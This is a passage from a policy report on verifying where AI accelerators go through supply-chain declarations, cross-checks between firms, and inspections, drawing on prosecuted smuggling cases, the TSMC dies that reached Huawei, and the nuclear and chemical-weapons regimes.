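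The two accounts are compatible. Nvidia doesn't run large server factories, so it would probably buy trays from contract manufacturers and sell them on to the brands. Wistron would keep its production line but have Nvidia as its customer. The evidence for the plan is still an analyst's report and some indirect support from a supplier, so whoever drafts an annex shouldn't assume that every Vera Rubin tray reaches the market this way.

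If the report is right, the board and tray stages will become more concentrated. Nvidia would need only a few manufacturers, most likely Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, and their declarations could cover nearly every Vera Rubin accelerator. The other builders would receive closed trays and only install them in racks. This would make accelerators easier to count, but tray makers, test houses and packaging plants would all work to Nvidia's orders and part numbers, so an error or omission in Nvidia's records could be repeated in all their declarations. Vera Rubin racks would still ship to data centres from many factories, under many brands.

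### What an assembler can declare

Factories already keep most of the information a declaration would need. Workers or machines scan each part as they install it, and the factory's software records which accelerator is on which board, which board is in which tray and which tray is in which rack. Manufacturers need this record for warranty claims and recalls. Once the server has power, its management controller, a small computer for remote maintenance, can also read the serial numbers of many installed parts.

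An assembler could truthfully declare the serial number of every accelerator it received and what happened to it. Suppose a plant receives 10,000 accelerators in a month. It installs 9,700 in servers it ships, returns 120 to the supplier, scraps 30 and has 150 left in stock. The four groups add up to 10,000, and each serial number should be in exactly one of them. For the 9,700 shipped accelerators, the plant would also declare the serial number of the server or tray, the buyer's name and the delivery address.

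The serial numbers have to match those in earlier declarations. A test house may record the identifier inside a chip's die, while the server factory scans a label on the finished board or module. The chip's designer would have to give the inspecting body a list that links the two identifiers.

"First buyer" also needs a careful definition. When Foxconn builds a rack for a cloud company and delivers it to that company's data centre, its declaration shows where the accelerators are. When a contract manufacturer builds a server for Dell, the first buyer is Dell and the address may be a warehouse, so only Dell's records show where the server went next. An agreement could solve this by requiring a declaration from whichever firm delivers the machine to someone who isn't a declarant.

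An assembler's declarations are more sensitive than those of a substrate maker or test house. Cloud companies don't publish how many accelerators each site has, and a list of deliveries would show competitors where they are expanding and how fast. Some buyers are armed forces and intelligence agencies. For these buyers, states might agree to list serial numbers but not addresses, so other states would not know the location of the hardware they are most suspicious about.

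An assembler can't say what a server will be used for. After the warranty ends, it may have no idea where the server is.

### How the link between chip and place breaks

Resale is the simplest way for an assembler's declaration to go out of date. The declaration names the first buyer, who can sell the server the next day. Servers often pass through a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches them on, so even an accurate first entry can be out of date within weeks. The record would stay current only if buyers had to report resales. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give them that duty, because it requires notice and approval for transfers of AI chips, but the assembler would not learn of the sale.

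Repairs change the record more slowly. If a data centre with 10,000 accelerators replaces 4% of them a year, up to 1,200 will no longer match the assembler's list after three years. The failed accelerators go back to a repair centre, which may fix some and send them out in other customers' machines. A repair centre therefore needs to report the same four groups as a factory, with the old and new serial numbers for each exchange.

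Assemblers also ship spare parts that are not installed in any machine. A customer with hundreds of racks will keep spare trays on site, and each spare GB200 tray has four working accelerators. The assembler can declare a spare tray and its delivery address, but not which rack it will go into. A large stock of spares would also be a convenient source of accelerators for an undeclared machine, so inspectors would want to see a returned or scrapped part for each spare used.

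An owner can also move a board with eight accelerators into another maker's server, while the original server keeps the serial number that appears in the declaration. An inspector who checks only the outside label would then record eight accelerators that are no longer there. The register should therefore track each accelerator by its own serial number and treat the server as a detail that can change.

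### Known owners and unknown addresses

Even with these breaks, a delivery address would fill a large gap, because outsiders know which companies own most frontier AI chips but not which buildings most of the chips are in. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the other 4.5 million into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million in the mixed group of smaller and unknown owners. The large data centres that Epoch AI identified from permits, company documents and satellite images house only about three million of the chips, or 15%, though a search that included smaller sites would find more.

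Assemblers could help most in detecting smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre half that size might escape a satellite search, but its 5,000 H100s would fill 625 eight-accelerator servers, which would show up in a list of deliveries if the owner bought them openly.

Regular declarations would cover only new machines. For chips already in use, an agreement could ask assemblers for a one-time declaration of past sales. US export rules require exporters to keep records for five years, so the larger firms should be able to produce this declaration. It would name the first owners of many of the 3.36 million chips in Epoch AI's mixed group, though some of those owners will have sold them since.

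### Servers that prosecutors say were bound for China

Court and government documents from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of how these declarations would have worked. All the cases concern goods under US export controls, though the Taiwanese charges are mainly for breach of trust and forgery. Most charges are still unproven.

The largest case involves servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They charged Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with the general manager of its Taiwan office and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun. Supermicro is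 not a defendant and says the three deceived it, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Sun pleaded guilty in November, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) named a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, and linked the servers to the company Megaspeed. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) says that Megaspeed is based in Singapore and that Shao is accused of financing its purchases.

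The servers left declared channels after the first sale. Supermicro's declaration would have listed their serial numbers, the Southeast Asian buyer and an address in the region, all matching the paperwork the company had at the time. Nothing on the form would have looked wrong except perhaps the volume. Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the volume, and they held shipments and began audits as purchases grew. Prosecutors say two of the defendants worked to get the holds lifted. Outside inspectors with the same figures could have asked whether the buyer had enough data-centre space and power, and Supermicro's managers could not have ordered them to stop.

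The serial numbers would have been most useful during a visit. An audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers on the buyer's premises, but prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China. The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection that December. Counting boxes was not enough, but inspectors with a declared list could have chosen 50 servers at random, had them switched on, and compared the accelerators' serial numbers with the list.

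The dollar amounts give only a rough idea of how many accelerators were involved. In a separate case, prosecutors valued 27 restricted servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers containing about 14,500 accelerators, though the true number may be lower because newer models cost more.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. The buyer was supposed to install them in a rented data centre in Taiwan, according to Techzine's *Nvidia employee suspected of smuggling Supermicro servers*. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. At eight accelerators per server, those 74 held 592 accelerators.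 Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56 servers before they left Taiwan.

Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that the accused include a manager at Nvidia, two managers at Supermicro, the head of a distributor and a project manager at a data-centre company. Supermicro's sales rules already required a visit to the customer for any order of eight servers or more. According to The Next Web (2026), prosecutors say the visit took place but two of the accused were in charge of it. A declaration would have repeated the false address, but an inspecting body that received it could have sent its own people to the data centre a month later, when at least 74 of the servers would have been missing. The delivery address would probably have exposed the diversion in this case, provided somebody outside the two companies checked it.

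The case with the $7.6 million order concerns Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade, a small computer seller in California. The Department of Justice alleges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, Kovar (2026) reports that the servers travelled through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One of Lui's alleged partners later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China.

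If EarthMade bought directly from the maker, the maker's declaration would have named an American company, and the servers would have been exported afterwards. An inspector might have wondered why so small a company needed $300 million of servers. Making EarthMade a declarant would have helped only by requiring Lui to give a location for each server that the maker's form showed he had received, and he could still have filed a false form.

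Some smuggling attempts fail before any server ships. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips. The supposed buyer, a company in Thailand, paid more than $20 million in advance. The sale collapsed after the server maker questioned who was really behind the order and the chip maker couldn't verify the user in Thailand. In April 2024, one of the men involved tried to order 500 servers from the same maker in the name of another Thai company, and failed again.

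Neither order would appear in a declaration of shipments, because nothing shipped. But refused orders are among the best warnings an inspecting body could get. A buyer turned away by one maker can try another, and makers don't normally tell their competitors about failed sales. The form should therefore have a line for large orders that the assembler refused or cancelled because it couldn't verify the customer.

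Loose accelerators are harder to trace. The Department of Justice says that a Texas man, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. A server assembler's declaration would cover these accelerators only if they had once been in one of its servers. A declaration from the maker of the boards or cards would at least give their serial numbers and first buyer.

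The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes another accelerator export case, in Florida. OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* puts the total at about $3.89 million, including some HPE machines. EconoTimes reports that the accelerators' buyer was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. Any inspector would have queried the agency's name on a form, but it would have appeared there only if the agency had bought directly from a declarant. Buying through a small dealer would have hidden it.

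US licensing may soon supply some of the same information. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Exporters name the buyer in the licence application, before the goods leave. The licence requirement doesn't cover sales within Taiwan or California, where two of these cases began.

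### Board makers alone or every integrator

A duty limited to firms that mount accelerators on boards would be fairly easy to run, because perhaps a dozen firms do this at scale for the large chip designers, and fewer will if Nvidia supplies finished trays. Their declarations would cover stand-alone servers, racks and plug-in cards, since the accelerators in all three must first be mounted on boards. The declarations would also give the inspecting body a count of accelerators from a different kind of firm than the packaging plant.

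But board makers mostly don't know where the accelerators end up. In the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases, a board maker would have reported deliveries to Supermicro but nothing about later buyers. Its declaration might have helped only in the cases above that involved loose accelerators. A duty on board makers alone therefore improves the count of accelerators but does little against diversion.

Including the server brands and the contract manufacturers that deliver straight to data centres would add most of the addresses to the declarations. Nvidia lists about 19 such companies, though some run factories in several countries. One of them is Supermicro, whose declarations would have given inspectors the serial numbers and addresses to check in both the Liaw case and the Taiwanese case.

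The remaining question is whether to include all small integrators, which handle few accelerators but carry a large part of the risk. Suppose that, of a million new accelerators, 950,000 reach users through the large firms and 50,000 through small integrators. Covering all the small ones might add several hundred declarants for 5% of the accelerators. But 50,000 accelerators would fill five data centres of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think a satellite would reliably find, and a smuggler is more likely to go to a small dealer than to Foxconn.

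Small integrators' declarations would be the least trustworthy, however, because a small integrator may have no compliance staff, and its owner may be the smuggler. The large firms' declarations can partly make up for this, since a small integrator has to buy its boards or servers from somebody. If each large firm names every business customer and the serial numbers that customer received, the inspecting body will know which small firms hold accelerators and can ask them to account for each one. This works best if small firms at least have to register and answer such requests, even if those below some size never file a regular declaration. It fails when accelerators pass through two or three unregistered dealers, so the large firms would have to refuse to supply any dealer that isn't on the register.

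## How cross-checks between declarations detect missing chips

Most goods in the accelerator supply chain appear in two firms' records, because one firm ships them and another receives them. A plant that secretly sells chips has to file a false declaration that still agrees with those of its suppliers and customers. This is harder at some production steps than at others. A packaging plant that ships a million accelerators a quarter could probably hide 10,000 of them in its scrap figures. A test house would have trouble hiding ten if the next firm had to list every serial number it received.

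### The balance for one production step

For any production step over any period:

units received = good units shipped + scrap + change in stock + unexplained difference

The unexplained difference is what remains after the plant has accounted for everything else. A small difference may come from a miscount or from parts that engineers took for a trial run without recording them. A large one means the records are poor or goods have disappeared.

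The table applies the balance to three consecutive steps over one quarter. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Received | Good units shipped | Scrapped or returned | Added to stock | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates to packages | 1,060,000 | 1,000,000 | 53,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Packages to tested chips | 1,000,000 | 960,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Tested chips to servers | 960,000 | 940,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 0 |

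A firm can make its own form balance because it chooses every number on it. The check therefore compares the sender's and recipient's figures for each transfer, which should match except for goods still in transit on the last day of the quarter. The packaging plant can't change the substrate maker's figure of 1,060,000 substrates delivered, and the test house separately reports how many packages arrived.

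The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same balance for uranium and plutonium, and calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". Its glossary distinguishes individually identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powder. The remainder for items should be zero, and any other result needs investigation. Some remainder is normal for bulk material, so inspectors test whether it is larger than measurement errors would explain. Small units such as fuel pellets count as bulk material if nobody identifies them individually.

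By this standard, accelerators with serial numbers are items. ABF film is bulk material, and its area is a poor guide to the number of chips. Substrates are in between, because a factory can count them exactly but may not mark each one.

A plant that diverts 10,000 accelerators will probably hide them under another heading rather than leave them unexplained. The IAEA lists several ways of doing this, including overstating shipments or discards, understating production, and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are present. False shipments require a customer who will confirm them, and any stock the plant declares must be there when inspectors count it. Overstating scrap is easier, because every packaging plant produces rejects and normally has no reason to keep them. Inspectors therefore have to estimate the plant's yield to judge whether the declared scrap is plausible.

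### How many accelerators a packaging plant could hide

In this illustrative example, a plant declares that it shipped 1,000,000 accelerators in a quarter. Inspectors believe its packaging yield is 95%, so they expect it to have used 1,000,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,053,000, substrates. At a yield of 94%, it would have needed about 1,064,000. An error of one percentage point in the yield therefore changes the expected substrate count by about 11,000.

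Suppose the inspectors' estimate of the yield is within one point of the truth about 95% of the time. Then 11,000 substrates is roughly two standard deviations, and one standard deviation (σ) is about 5,500. The inspectors investigate if the plant received at least 11,000 (2σ) more substrates than its declared output and stock would explain. An honest plant will trigger an investigation by chance in about 2.3% of quarters.

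Now suppose the plant makes another 10,000 accelerators, sells them secretly and declares their substrates as scrap. For simplicity, ignore the 500 or so extra substrates it would spoil in making them. The excess is slightly below the alarm level, so whether the inspectors notice depends on the error in their yield estimate. The probability of an alarm is:

Φ(10,000 ÷ 5,500 − 2) = Φ(−0.18) ≈ 0.43

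Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than x standard deviations above its average. The plant would go undetected more than half the time.

Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold to 1σ, which would raise the probability of detection to 79%. But an honest plant would then set off the alarm in 16% of quarters. With 20 plants reporting every quarter, inspectors would have about 13 false alarms a year instead of two, and might start to treat alarms as routine.

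Inspectors are more likely to detect repeated diversion from annual totals than from a single quarter's figures if the errors in their quarterly yield estimates are independent. If the plant diverts 10,000 accelerators in each of four quarters, the total is 40,000. The independent errors partly cancel out, so σ for the year is only twice the quarterly figure, or 11,000. The probability of an alarm on the annual total rises to Φ(40,000 ÷ 11,000 − 2), or about 0.95.

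If the yield figure is wrong in the same direction and by the same amount every quarter, the errors don't cancel out. The annual σ is then four times the quarterly figure, or 22,000, and the probability stays at 0.43 however long the diversion continues. This is the more realistic assumption for a plant that cheats, because it can understate its yield from the first day of a new product onward. It can also conceal improvements. If the yield rises from 95% to 97%, the same 1,053,000 substrates produce about 21,000 more accelerators, which the plant can sell without buying extra parts.

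A plant that needs only 10,000 accelerators can also divert them slowly. If it takes 2,500 a quarter for a year, the annual total has only a 14% chance of triggering an alarm, even if errors are independent. The IAEA calls this "protracted diversion" and looks for it through the balance, and it uses extra inspections between the annual stock counts to look for sudden removals.

The assumed error is not especially large. A σ of 5,500 is about 0.5% of the substrates, which is also the relative uncertainty the IAEA expects for a plant making plutonium fuel. The IAEA's figures for other plants range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing. Its figures for separate stores of scrap (4%) and waste (25%) are much higher, so rejects are hard to account for in the nuclear industry too. An error of 0.5% is still a problem for chip inspectors, because 0.5% of a million units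 is thousands of accelerators.

### What 10,000 hidden accelerators could do

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold for declaring a cluster at 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection may fail below about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the power that 10,000 H100s use. A data centre of that size has large water-cooled machinery that looks out of place on such a small building. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

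A single quarter's diversion in the example could therefore supply a data centre at the edge of what satellites reliably find. That limit is counted in H100s, however, and newer accelerators use more power. A rack of 72 draws 120 kilowatts, so 10,000 would need about 17 megawatts, and a satellite would probably reveal them if they were all in one place. But about 6,000 would fit under the 10-megawatt limit, and diverting only that many would also lower the plant's chance of an alarm from 43% to 18%. The owner could also divide 10,000 accelerators between two sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centres work as one.

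The limit is uncertain. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also think an owner who deliberately tried might conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart suggest that searching may work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but they trust it less than following chips from the factory. A lost accelerator is hard to find because it looks like any other computer equipment from a distance.

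### Serial numbers and inspected scrap

Once chips have passed final test, inspectors can track them by serial number and don't need to estimate yield. In the table, the test house ships 960,000 chips, and each serial number should appear on an assembler's list within 90 days. If 10,000 don't, inspectors know which chips are missing and where the test house sent them. They could notice even one missing chip this way.

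If workers misread one label in a thousand, 960 of the 960,000 numbers would fail to match at first, even if no chips were missing. A thief might hide a few hundred stolen chips among these errors, but not 10,000, and only until a second scan resolved most of the errors. A thief who put copied labels on other chips would create duplicates in the register, and inspectors could then read the identifier inside the die to tell which chip was the original.

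Matching would miss 10,000 accelerators that the packaging plant removed before final test and called scrap, because they would never appear on the test house's list. An agreement could start the list earlier by having the foundry use the die identifiers from wafer test to list every good die it sent for packaging. Each die would then have to be accounted for in a finished accelerator, in stock or in scrap. To hide 10,000 two-die accelerators, the plant would have to explain what happened to 20,000 particular dies, and scrap would be the only convenient explanation.

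Inspectors could close that gap if the plant kept its rejects until they had counted them and watched their destruction. In the example, this means 53,000 packages a quarter, or fewer than 600 a day, which one supervised crushing machine could probably handle. Inspectors would no longer need to estimate the yield. If counting errors had a standard deviation of 500 units, inspectors would almost certainly detect a diversion of 10,000 units and have a 98% chance of detecting one of 2,000.

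The plant could try to fill the scrap bins with dummies, such as bare substrates. It would have to declare about 63,000 rejects, of which 10,000 (16%) would be dummies. An inspector who opened 20 at random and read the die identifiers would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy. The identifiers would also prevent the plant from presenting the same rejects twice or borrowing another plant's. Inspectors wouldn't have to know whether a reject had failed its tests, because nobody can use a destroyed package, so the plant could keep its test results confidential.

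Inspecting scrap is much less useful without an outside figure for the parts a plant received. The plant could leave 10,000 substrates out of its receipts and 10,000 accelerators out of its shipments, and its form would still balance. The substrate maker's declaration would reveal the omission. The memory maker's would too, though less precisely, because the same memory stacks may fit several products.

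### When a second declaration is independent

Two declarations can agree because both are true or because the same person arranged both. Shared ownership is the easiest connection to check between the companies making them. TSMC, for example, could leave a batch out of both its interposer count and its package count, but it could not leave that batch out of Ibiden's substrate count or KYEC's test count.

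Companies with different owners may still answer to the same government. KYEC and TSMC are both headquartered in Taiwan, while Ibiden is in Japan. The two governments would have to cooperate to order all three companies to falsify their figures.

The firms also have to count for themselves. If a substrate maker copies its declared quantity from the customer's order, its form only repeats the customer's figure. Even honest, separate counts can share an error. Suppose inspectors estimate a plant's output from substrates and again from memory stacks, each with a σ of 5,500. If the errors are independent, averaging the two estimates raises the chance of detecting 10,000 hidden accelerators from 43% to 72%. If both estimates depend on the same wrong yield, the chance stays at 43%. The actual chance is probably in between, because in TSMC's process a failure before the interposer reaches the substrate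 wastes memory but no substrate, while a later failure wastes both.

A supplier's incentives matter as much as its ownership. A substrate maker bills for every good unit, so if it left 10,000 out of its declaration, the declaration would contradict its invoices and accounts. It would be taking that risk for the packaging plant's benefit and would probably want to be paid for it. A supplier that depends on one customer might agree to hide units more readily. Nvidia's prepayments to substrate makers and KYEC give it more influence over those firms, though they don't make the firms dishonest.

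Cross-checks can't detect deception by a customer that directs the whole supply chain. For example, Nvidia could order accelerators under the part number of a network chip. Every supplier would then honestly declare the wrong product, and all the quantities would match. To detect this, inspectors would have to open sample packages and compare them with the declared design.

The customer would find it much harder to have 10,000 accelerators left out of every count. Firms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would all have to omit matching quantities of substrates, memory and packages, and people at each would know. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many claims, including those about chip production. If each firm had, to take an invented figure, a 5% chance a year of someone reporting the fraud, a scheme involving six firms would have a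 26% chance of exposure that year. The risk grows with each firm involved.

The objection is stronger when a government orders the false declarations. Scher and Thiergart assume that the likely cheater is a state prepared to spend billions of dollars. China could instruct its foundries, memory makers, substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers to file matching false figures. The balances would all add up, and inspectors would get an alarm only by chance, in 2.3% of cases, the same rate as for honest plants. Requiring Chinese substrate makers and test houses to file as well would therefore add very little evidence against such a scheme.

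Cross-checks still have some value for goods that China imports, such as film from Japan or test machines from Japan and the United States. China may import fewer of these goods in future. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies. They aim for over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

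China might raise the same objection about firms in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the United States. It could regard them as a single bloc and refuse to accept Ibiden's figures as a check on TSMC's. It would probably want its own inspectors to count samples at these firms' plants. Declarations from substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers therefore protect well against a dishonest company or group of employees, but poorly against a government that controls every firm in the comparison.

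### Declared lines and undeclared lines

Before concluding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The same distinction matters for chips, because a balance covers only declared production. If a hidden plant declares neither its parts nor its products, inspectors have no balance to check and need a supplier or customer to report dealing with it.

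| What happens | Outer firm that could reveal it | What inspectors would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A declared packaging plant diverts packages before final test | Substrate maker | More substrates than the declared packages and normal scrap explain |
| Someone diverts working chips after final test | Server assembler | Serial numbers that never arrive |
| A declared packaging plant runs a secret shift | Substrate maker | Deliveries missing from the plant's own form |
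| A hidden packaging plant buys from a declared substrate maker | Substrate maker | Deliveries to an unknown address |
| A hidden packaging plant uses a declared test house | Test house | Chips from a sender that isn't a declarant |
| A hidden server factory buys tested chips | Test house | Deliveries to an unknown address |

Declarations from substrate makers help in most of these cases because a packaging plant needs substrates whether or not it declares its work. Test houses' declarations are much less likely to reveal a hidden packaging plant, because its owner can test the chips on spare server boards. Interposer makers' declarations could reveal the same deliveries as substrate makers' declarations, but only for the few accelerators whose interposers are bought from another company.

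A state that hid its substrate production as well would avoid all the checks in the table. Inspectors would then have to look for unusual sales of film, vacuum presses or testers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret fab able to make frontier AI chips, because such a fab would be too large and complex. A hidden packaging line would therefore still need logic dies from a known fab, obtained either with the fab's knowledge or by deceiving it.

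### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Huawei obtained its dies by deception. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions, but later made logic dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators on orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company and writes that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies through it in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024).

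Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than two million Ascend 910B dies, while the chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. Huawei's newer 910C accelerator uses two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. The dies would therefore be enough for between 750,000 and 1.1 million working 910Cs.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. Together these accelerators contained about two million dies or slightly more. Some of the dies came from the Chinese foundry SMIC, but most could have come from TSMC.

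If TSMC delivered two million dies evenly over two years, it shipped 250,000 a quarter, which would have raised an alarm in any balance that covered them. But nothing was missing from TSMC's accounts, because it had made the dies, sold them and shipped them to the customer that ordered them.

The deception came to light when the chip-analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC die, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported on 22 October 2024. TechInsights alerted TSMC, which then told the US authorities, according to Bicheno's *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (2024). Reuters' sources said that Sophgo's orders matched the die in the Huawei product, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*.

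By then, Huawei had probably received most of the dies. The discovery had also depended on a private company deciding to open the right product. TechInsights (2025) then analysed a 910C as well. China's commerce ministry later put the company on its Unreliable Entities List for its reporting on the TSMC dies, according to the policy journal American Affairs. An agreement could give inspectors the right to buy and open finished accelerators, which would cost little compared with permanently monitoring factories.

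TSMC could have filed accurate production declarations throughout, listing Sophgo as the customer along with the die size, quantity and delivery address. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, so two million dies needed at least 25,000 wafers. That is a large order, but its size alone would not have linked it to Huawei.

Following the dies into packages would have been a stronger check. Moolenaar's letter describes them as unpackaged when TSMC exported them, so another plant had to package them. If an agreement had required a packaging plant to account for every such die within six months, inspectors would have seen either two million dies with no matching packages or a declaration that linked them to a Huawei product. This check needs only core declarants, but it must cover every advanced packaging plant, including those in China.

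Memory declarations might also have raised questions. CSIS reports that Huawei stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory for at least a year of production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. Samsung's declaration would have listed large memory shipments to buyers that had declared no logic dies to use with the memory.

Substrate makers could have given inspectors another lead. Huawei needed at least one substrate for every accelerator, and each had to fit the Ascend package. A maker outside China would have known the package's size and the buyer's name. Inspectors could have noticed that one company was buying dies without substrates while another was buying accelerator substrates without a known source of dies. If Chinese firms made the substrates, inspectors would have had to rely on declarations from companies that Beijing could instruct.

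A test house could have provided the most direct evidence. If the dies had identifiers giving their production lot and wafer, and a test house had reported those identifiers, inspectors could have traced a Huawei accelerator to Sophgo's order in TSMC's records, even if the paperwork misstated the customer. But Huawei could have tested the chips itself or used a Chinese firm willing to leave them out of its declarations.

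Server declarations would have been hard to check against chipmaking capacity alone. If Huawei, which builds its own servers, had truthfully declared its 507,000 accelerators for 2024, inspectors would have asked whether SMIC could have made the dies. CSIS reports that SMIC gets about 16 fully working dies per wafer. At that rate, 507,000 dies would have taken about 32,000 wafers, less than two months of SMIC's reported capacity for such chips, so Huawei's figure would have looked plausible. To find the gap between Huawei's declaration and SMIC's production, inspectors would have needed SMIC's actual output of Ascend dies.

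US regulators have since focused on the foundries. CSIS expected the foundry rule of January 2025 to make this route almost impossible, even with shell companies. It also warned that an approved designer might be tempted to pass TSMC's chips on to Huawei. In August 2026 Moolenaar complained that it was unclear whether foundries still had to carry out the rule's checks before sending unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. The confusion began in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the related AI Diffusion rule.

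The bureau changed both rules on 19 November 2026. It formally removed most of the AI Diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also gave foundries and OSATs fewer ways to clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. TSMC reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

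A Korean news report by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the bureau sharply reduced the role of approved OSATs to stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. An OSAT's statement about a chip is a weak check on such a buyer, because the buyer may also be the OSAT's customer and the source of its information. The OSAT's own count of the packages it made would be better evidence if inspectors could compare it with the foundry's count of dies.

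## Wide declaration systems in chemical, nuclear and tobacco control

Three existing agreements raised the question of how far a duty to declare should extend beyond the controlled product. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of ordinary chemical plants, many of which make none of the chemicals on its lists. Nuclear inspectors receive declarations about workshops that make machine parts and handle no uranium. The World Health Organization's protocol on illicit tobacco left open whether to control suppliers of materials such as cigarette filters. The chemical convention is the most useful of the three for chip declarations because exporters' and importers' figures are compared worldwide every year, and most of the large figures don't match.

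### Chemical plants that make nothing on the lists

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene and triethanolamine, are ordinary industrial products that an army could use as weapons or turn into them. A state must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. Sites that make more than 200 tonnes are also open to inspection, according to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

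The convention also covers "other chemical production facilities", whose products are on none of the schedules. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state to list any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. The state must also list any site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that many chemical weapons contain. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The drafters included these plants because of their equipment, since a pesticide plant may need only modest changes to make chemical weapons.

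The form for these plants is short and gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and output within a broad range such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. It omits customers and exact quantities, so a competitor would learn little from it and an inspector couldn't use it to check anyone else's figures.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, publishes the number of sites of each type. The site figures below are for the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025), and the inspection figures are for 2025 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

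| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 |

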